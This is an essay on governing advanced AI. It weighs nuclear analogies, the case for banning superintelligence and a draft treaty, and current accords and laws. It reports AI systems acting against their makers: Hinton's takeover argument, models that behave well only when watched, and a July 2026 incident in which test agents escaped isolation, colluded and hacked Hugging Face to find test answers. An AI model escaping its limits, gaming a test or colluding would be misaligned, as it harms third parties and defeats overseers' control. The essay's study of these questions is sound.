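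The name "IAEA for AI" can also mislead people about how much power the agency would have. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council, but it can't shut down a plant. Sam Altman of OpenAI has separately suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power plants and can close them. An international body able to stop a dangerous training run would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which governments rejected.

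*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises perhaps the best objection. The IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, and nothing comparable exists for an AI model's abilities. Without a substitute, an AI agency would have the IAEA's form but not the knowledge that gives the IAEA its authority. Counting chips would supply part of that knowledge, but it would not show what a model can do.

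Horowitz and Kahn reject the whole nuclear framework, not just the agency. They think it gets three things wrong:

- AI has uses almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.
- AI has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably keep from everyone else.
- Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

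They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage technologies that many people already have.

The argument about AI's many uses is convincing. The argument about inputs is partly right, but it compares chip controls that can be evaded with an idealised nuclear regime. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network evaded nuclear controls too, and those controls were still worth having.

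The argument about gradual value could support limits on AI as well as oppose them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs less monitoring when a little cheating brings only a small advantage. If AI's value rises gradually, a country that trained a model slightly over the limit would gain little, and its rival could tolerate some uncertainty. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. They called the idea "ambiguous and unproven" in June 2025, when superintelligence seemed more distant than it does now. If superintelligence would bring such a lead, a limit would need very good detection of cheating.

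Klyman and Piliero draw some of their alternatives from biology. They want companies to assess the risks of an advanced model in a secure facility before releasing it. They would also apply standards like those for gain-of-function research on lethal pathogens to developers whose systems could cause a massive cyberattack. They see the Biological Weapons Convention as another possible model because it works without a global inspectorate. The comparison with biology covers several features that the nuclear comparison misses, including self-copying, accidental escape and research that is both defensive and dangerous.

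But biology is a poor model for enforcement, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. A risk assessment by the company that wants to sell the product also deserves some suspicion. The comparison also leaves out an advantage that AI regulators have, which is that training a frontier model takes a very large number of scarce chips, whereas biologists can work in thousands of ordinary laboratories.

Klyman and Piliero also recommend rules on behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe do. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies required warning of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest that governments could similarly announce large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, an approach that would suit AI, whose development companies lead. Their other example, a 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial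 secrets through hacking, is less encouraging, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Others draw on different parts of the nuclear comparison. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* argues that AI is less like a sudden nuclear war than a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI has suggested that the closest parallel may be the early Cold War as a whole, when a range of new technologies changed security together. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) think that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

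*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that no analogy captures AI exactly but uses the nuclear one, partly because AI researchers already know about nuclear deterrence. Their familiarity makes the analogy useful for explaining a danger, but it is a weak reason for choosing a policy.

Hatz examined 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI and found several uses for the comparison that don't require the technologies to be alike. Researchers take concepts such as deterrence from the nuclear field, or study failures such as the Baruch Plan to learn what to avoid. They also cite the proposals of 1946 to show that serious people once considered handing a technology over to an international body. Hatz concludes that critics who make the usual objection, that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, overlook much of the comparison's purpose.

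This is a fair defence of the research, and the lessons from failure seem the most useful. But Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear field to give advice about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without enough nuclear history. Most people who considered the comparison useless would not have written such a work, so we can't use the review to judge how often the comparison helps. The 1946 proposals also show only that governments discussed radical control, which they didn't adopt even a year after Hiroshima.

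### A technology that may act against its makers

None of these comparisons covers a system that may pursue aims its makers didn't intend. A bomb has no aims, and a germ can escape and spread but can't plan or mislead the people studying it. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist, left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks. In McNamara's summary, Hinton argues that AI might be different because it sets itself smaller goals on the way to its final task, and gaining control would help with almost any task. A sufficiently manipulative system might take control without people noticing.

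Many experts were unconvinced, and critics whom McNamara cites saw little hard evidence of a threat to human survival. They thought the nuclear comparison distracted from more realistic problems, such as AI that malfunctions while running a power grid. Hinton's argument doesn't establish that an advanced system would try to take over. But there is now evidence for the narrower claim that a system can do harm while its makers are still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

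The possibility that an AI system may act by itself weakens the rules on behaviour that several of these writers recommend. The Geneva Protocol could ban the use of gas and leave stockpiles alone because a gas attack requires someone to decide to use the gas. Such an AI system could cause harm before anyone decided to use it. Governments would therefore also have to supervise development and testing, which are much harder to observe from outside than use is.

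It also changes what a safety lock has to do. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser, who wanted to find an AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons, a safety technology that each side would be glad for its rival to have. Nuclear locks only have to stop people, but a lock on an advanced AI system would have to work against the system itself, which might look for ways around it or behave well only while being watched.

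The same danger could make agreement easier, because a country that won the race might not control what it had built. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as less favourable for cooperation than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are one person's judgements. The argument that developers are trapped in a race applies only if each of them gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. A government that expected to lose control of its system would not gain by continuing, and might hold back if it believed its rivals would too. But few governments seem to expect this, and Hatz lists the lack of agreement about AI's risks among the main differences from the years after Hiroshima.

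## What is the case for banning superintelligence, and how would a ban work?

People who want to ban superintelligence mostly don't fear that a rival would use it as a weapon. They expect whoever built it to lose control of it, and they think everyone could die as a result. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people.
2. Losing control of such a system could be irreversible.
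3. Supervision works by finding mistakes and correcting them, so it fails if the first serious mistake is also the last.
4. Nobody can reliably predict how much more development would produce such a system.

If all four are true, governments should stop development well before the danger point.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has made the most detailed case for a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that an AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. The training process sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers have already failed to stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying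 to users. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

The history of other technologies supports the premise about supervision. The NIH could correct its early rules on recombinant DNA because nothing terrible had happened in the meantime. At Sellafield, dissolved nuclear fuel leaked for eight months before anyone noticed, but the company could still clean it up.

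### Which premise do the critics reject?

Some critics doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. The technology writer Paris Marx has called the extinction scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more powerful and distracts from ordinary harms (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Companies do have a motive to exaggerate, but many of the people giving these warnings want the companies to stop, so they are probably not trying to promote the products.

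AI companies tend to dispute the premise about control. Anthropic, for example, hopes to automate much of AI safety research using AI. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," which also assumes that the winner can control it.

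Another group thinks society can adapt by building defences, as it has with most dangerous technologies, so losing control of one system need not be final. Scher and colleagues answer that attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, such as biology, and that one such field would be enough. Those who prefer gradual regulation mainly dispute the last premise because they expect dangerous abilities to arrive slowly enough for regulators to update the rules in time.

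The case for a ban doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would be catastrophic. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. These estimates are educated guesses with no past cases to check them against, so a low estimate is as hard to justify as a high one.

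### Who wants a ban, and for how long?

The best-known appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. These conditions make the ban a moratorium, but the statement doesn't say who would decide when they have been met, so it could last for decades if experts remained divided.

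The Future of Life Institute lists 71,390 signatures on the statement's website. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The poll doesn't show how many people would accept the inspections and lost products that a ban would involve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case for a ban to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, they complain that governments regulate housing, nuclear power and new medicines far too much. They still support banning superintelligence because they think it would kill everyone, whoever built it.

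Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its soil and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, he recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before testing the bomb, they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Browne writes that today's AI scientists cannot offer such reassurance.

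A British ban would have some effect, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but the company could move the work abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that even an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Browne's plan therefore depends on the coalition.

A single company could also pause training without waiting for others. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which the company moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't pause too. This limits what the company loses by going first. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised one-company pauses, but Irving thinks the criticism applies only to a pause without such conditions.

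US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders wants the ban to be permanent, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

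### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a complete treaty, with 15 articles and notes on the precedents for each. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run it day to day.

The treaty limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. It counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

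| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

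The main limit is below what leading developers already used in 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and approve every transfer. Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing.

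**Research.** The most unusual part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways of training a model across many small sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Without such a ban, better training methods would soon make the limits on computing ineffective. The table shows how soon this would happen for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay undeclared, if the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

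| Years of further research | FLOP needed to match a model that now takes 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

Officials would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise a free-speech problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and no court has definitively ruled on whether that is constitutional.

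**Inspections.** A member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year. But the Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this system, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. To monitor each other, the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

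To enforce the ban, members would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the facility, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

A member could withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This clause is meant to close a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea could leave while keeping what it had built. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips, however, so the clause depends on the threat of force.

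**Ending the ban.** Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success solving safety problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence. These conditions appear in the paper but not in the treaty's articles, under which the treaty has unlimited duration. Since the council can amend the treaty only by consensus, either power could keep the ban in force indefinitely. It is also unclear how researchers could show that a method works on superintelligence without building something close to it.

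### Have governments stopped technologies like this before?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments slow down or license many things, from new drugs to hairdressing. This shows that governments can regulate, but most of these examples are permits within one country. Even uranium enrichment, their main example, is still allowed under supervision.

Matthijs Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog is more relevant because it includes technologies that governments abandoned completely. It matters how useful those technologies were. The ones in the top three rows of the table offered a real advantage, while the ones in the bottom three offered little.

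| Technology | What was lost | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, in most countries that considered them | A strong deterrent, though many had an ally's protection | Mainly alliances, cost and pressure |
| Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns | Effective weapons, though the country was at peace | Government policy, for about 250 years |
| OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | An early form of the internet | A Soviet committee cancelled it |
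| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Little, since missiles could do the job | Cost and safety |
| Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb | Little, since smaller bombs could already destroy any city | It never left the drawing board |
| Changing the weather in wartime | Little, since the effects were hard to measure | Treaties |

Even the more useful technologies are weak precedents. The shoguns had no serious rival, and Soviet officials probably didn't understand what they were giving up. The Soviet decision didn't stop the Americans from building the internet. None of these cases involved competitors jointly giving up something that each expected to decide the contest between them. The INF Treaty came closer, but both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

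Maas thinks, probably rightly, that people often assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, and some useful technologies may be missing from the list. But he finds that AI lacks features that made restraint easier. Several of the abandoned projects had a single owner and would have earned nothing for years, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement. The proposed moratorium on mirror life has the same advantage over a ban on AI, since nobody yet makes money from the steps leading to mirror life.

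Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence belongs with the technologies that offer little, because a machine that kills its owner offers no advantage. This reply is sound if governments accept that nobody could control superintelligence. The historical record is therefore not enough on its own to justify a ban. It suggests that governments would give up superintelligence if they believed the warnings, but Trump's remarks about winning suggest that his government doesn't believe them.

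### Where would the line be?

Nobody has a test for superintelligence. The draft treaty defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, which include the abilities to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The term is also confusing because Trump now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

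Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The article also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection about existing systems is strong, especially since Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

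The draft treaty avoids the problem by limiting how much computing can be used to build a model. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Its drafters admit that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, but a limit can still work if it is set below the point where models become dangerous. Such a limit also forbids many harmless models.

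### What would people lose?

Yudkowsky and Soares say people could keep chatbots like ChatGPT, and medical AI could continue under supervision if it stayed narrow. They add that nobody would enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Those who favour eventually building one reply that a long delay is also dangerous because, as Maas notes, a safe superintelligence could help prevent other disasters.

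The case for a ban depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose a safe superintelligence would halve that number, so each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so removing that risk would justify a delay of about 27 years. If the chance were 1%, removing it would justify less than three years. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay, while removing only half the risk would justify half the delay. People who disagree about a ban may therefore disagree mainly about the probability of disaster and how much a ban would reduce it.

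### Could someone build it in secret?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

They reply that sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers would help to expose such a cluster. They also consider a model trained with that much computing harmless if its developers used the methods of 2025. But that condition makes the treaty depend on its ban on research, which is the hardest part to check. They concede that a search for a different route to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

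### Who would hold the power?

A ban would give governments the right to track chips, question researchers and attack facilities abroad. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a controllable superintelligence might give unrivalled power to one to ten people at a private company.

That is a good argument for public control, but it doesn't justify the privileges of the two leading governments. The council could ask members to act against a smaller country, while the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Force may also work less well than the authors hope. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

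### What happens when the ban ends?

If chips and ideas accumulated during a ban, AI's abilities could jump suddenly when the ban ended, leaving little time to find mistakes. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasted five years, while research continued at the rate in the table above and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. Developers would start again with the equivalent of about 7,800 times as much computing as before (243 from research × 32 from chips).

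The draft treaty's research ban partly answers this problem. The Executive Council may also limit the number of new chips each year, but does not have to. If research stopped and the stock of chips grew by 10% a year, the jump after five years would be only about 1.6 times. Some progress would surely continue despite the ban, and a country that broke out early could exploit it before the others. The objection applies more strongly to the Statement on Superintelligence, because it sets no limits on chips or research in the meantime.

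### How much time is left?

Both sides cite the speed of AI development in 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Reason cites the same estimate as evidence that the bill's ban on systems that accelerate research might apply to existing models.

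Supporters of a ban also point to that summer's incidents with AI agents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May, but the company disclosed this only at the end of July. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments shouldn't wait for "another warning shot". The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a system and be slow to say so. But OpenAI survived the mistake and could learn from it, so the incidents also give some support to the view that warnings will come before a disaster.

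The speed is also a problem for the draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues wrote assuming that existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them, which would require much more intrusive checks. METR's estimate suggests that models have reached this point or are close to it, and a limit on training would not stop an existing model from doing research.

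## How is advanced AI restricted and supervised now, and what stronger supervision is proposed?

No major government limits how capable its companies' AI models may be. The leading developers are constrained by voluntary promises, a few laws that mostly require them to assess and disclose risks, and American limits on who may use the most advanced chips. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested those promises, and by the end of the year even the head of a leading AI company was asking for binding rules.

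### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the government's new official term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord asks for:

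1. Internal controls monitor a frontier model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

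The accord creates no legal duties but allows that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start".

The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so the committees may meet before they have any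 audit to read.

Under the accord, companies mostly govern themselves. Its one feature of stewardship is an outside auditor. Each company chooses and pays its auditor and decides what to do about the findings. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must apply legal standards, and a regulator can punish them if they don't. Under the accord, the signatories work out AI safety standards among themselves at regular meetings.

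A separate executive order, signed in June, lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objections (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The details of the review are confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The task force has 120 days from mid-October to do its own work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its recommendations should come around February 2027.

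### Rules with legal force

| | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law | US chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Nothing, legally | Selling a very large model in Europe without assessing and reducing its risks | Breaking one's own published safety framework, or failing to report serious incidents | Supplying advanced chips to China without a licence, directly or through some foreign data centres |
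| Who may continue? | Everyone | Developers that meet the duties | Developers that meet the duties | Licence holders, and anyone outside the restricted group |
| Who checks? | Auditors hired by the company, and its board | The European Commission | State officials, mostly by reading reports | The Commerce Department |
| How does the rule change? | By agreement | The Commission can adjust the threshold, but most changes need a new law | By a new state law | By a new rule from the department |
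| What follows a breach? | Embarrassment | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines, prison or loss of export rights |

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above a tenth of that amount. Under the Act, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to the model and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw it. But the developer's duties apply only to models put on the European market, so they may not cover an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory.

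California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies in full to developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

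Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum European fine would have been more than $10 billion, or ten thousand times the Californian maximum.

California's law relies on frameworks that companies write themselves, describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take if they find them. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Time* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train stronger models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. Both changes follow from competition. The main weakness of self-policing is that a company that holds back alone may only lose its place to a less careful one,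 even if everyone acts in good faith.

The chip controls are the strictest of these rules, but their purpose is different. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the limits several times. Chinese developers could still use such chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

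The chip controls can probably slow China's developers. They don't make American models safer, because they limit who can get the chips but don't restrict what anyone trains on them.

### Does self-policing work?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but about 700 AI agents got past the barriers and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

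OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at the company studying what the agents had done. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents were supposed to be separate from one another but found a way to cooperate, and so achieved things that none could have done alone.

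California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

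OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026)). This is partly true. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. But the reply is a better argument for industry-wide rules than for leaving the industry alone, and it doesn't answer the charge about disclosure. If the state's figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents until a government with legal powers started asking questions.

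The case also shows that existing law fits this kind of accident poorly. California sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its new AI law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, apart from some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000 if each incident counted as one violation. The state may argue for a much higher count, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

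Self-policing depends on executives listening to their own safety staff. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic's record has been examined more closely than most, partly because it publishes long risk reports and invited METR to review one. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against its intentions. METR's best guess, in its October 2026 review, was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Outside reviewers also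 found gaps in how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally.

METR's reason for reassurance is temporary, since the abilities in question are growing quickly. The review is still some evidence in favour of voluntary openness, because a company gave outsiders access and they published an unflattering conclusion. OpenAI did much the same after the July attack, but neither company has given outsiders the right to return uninvited.

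### The pacing proposals

Many people inside the companies want more than the accord provides. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, a more modest request than a ban.

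Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers:

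- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- **Resident evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and check whether its safety practices work as described.
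- **Power to block.** The government could stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement. If each model immediately helped build the next, a hidden fault could pass through several generations before anyone noticed. The wait gives evaluators time to look for faults before a new model influences its successors.

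Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. He also opposes giving companies that comply any protection from lawsuits, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He still rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

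Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company has brought in resident evaluators, will try a 14-day wait after each model that advances the frontier, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

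The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, tried to work out how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
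| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may be a real commercial sacrifice but gain little time for safety, because the company's other research continued. These numbers come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain.

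The estimates for the longer wait may also be too favourable. They assume the wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" abilities. A company could make many small improvements and claim that none was significant.

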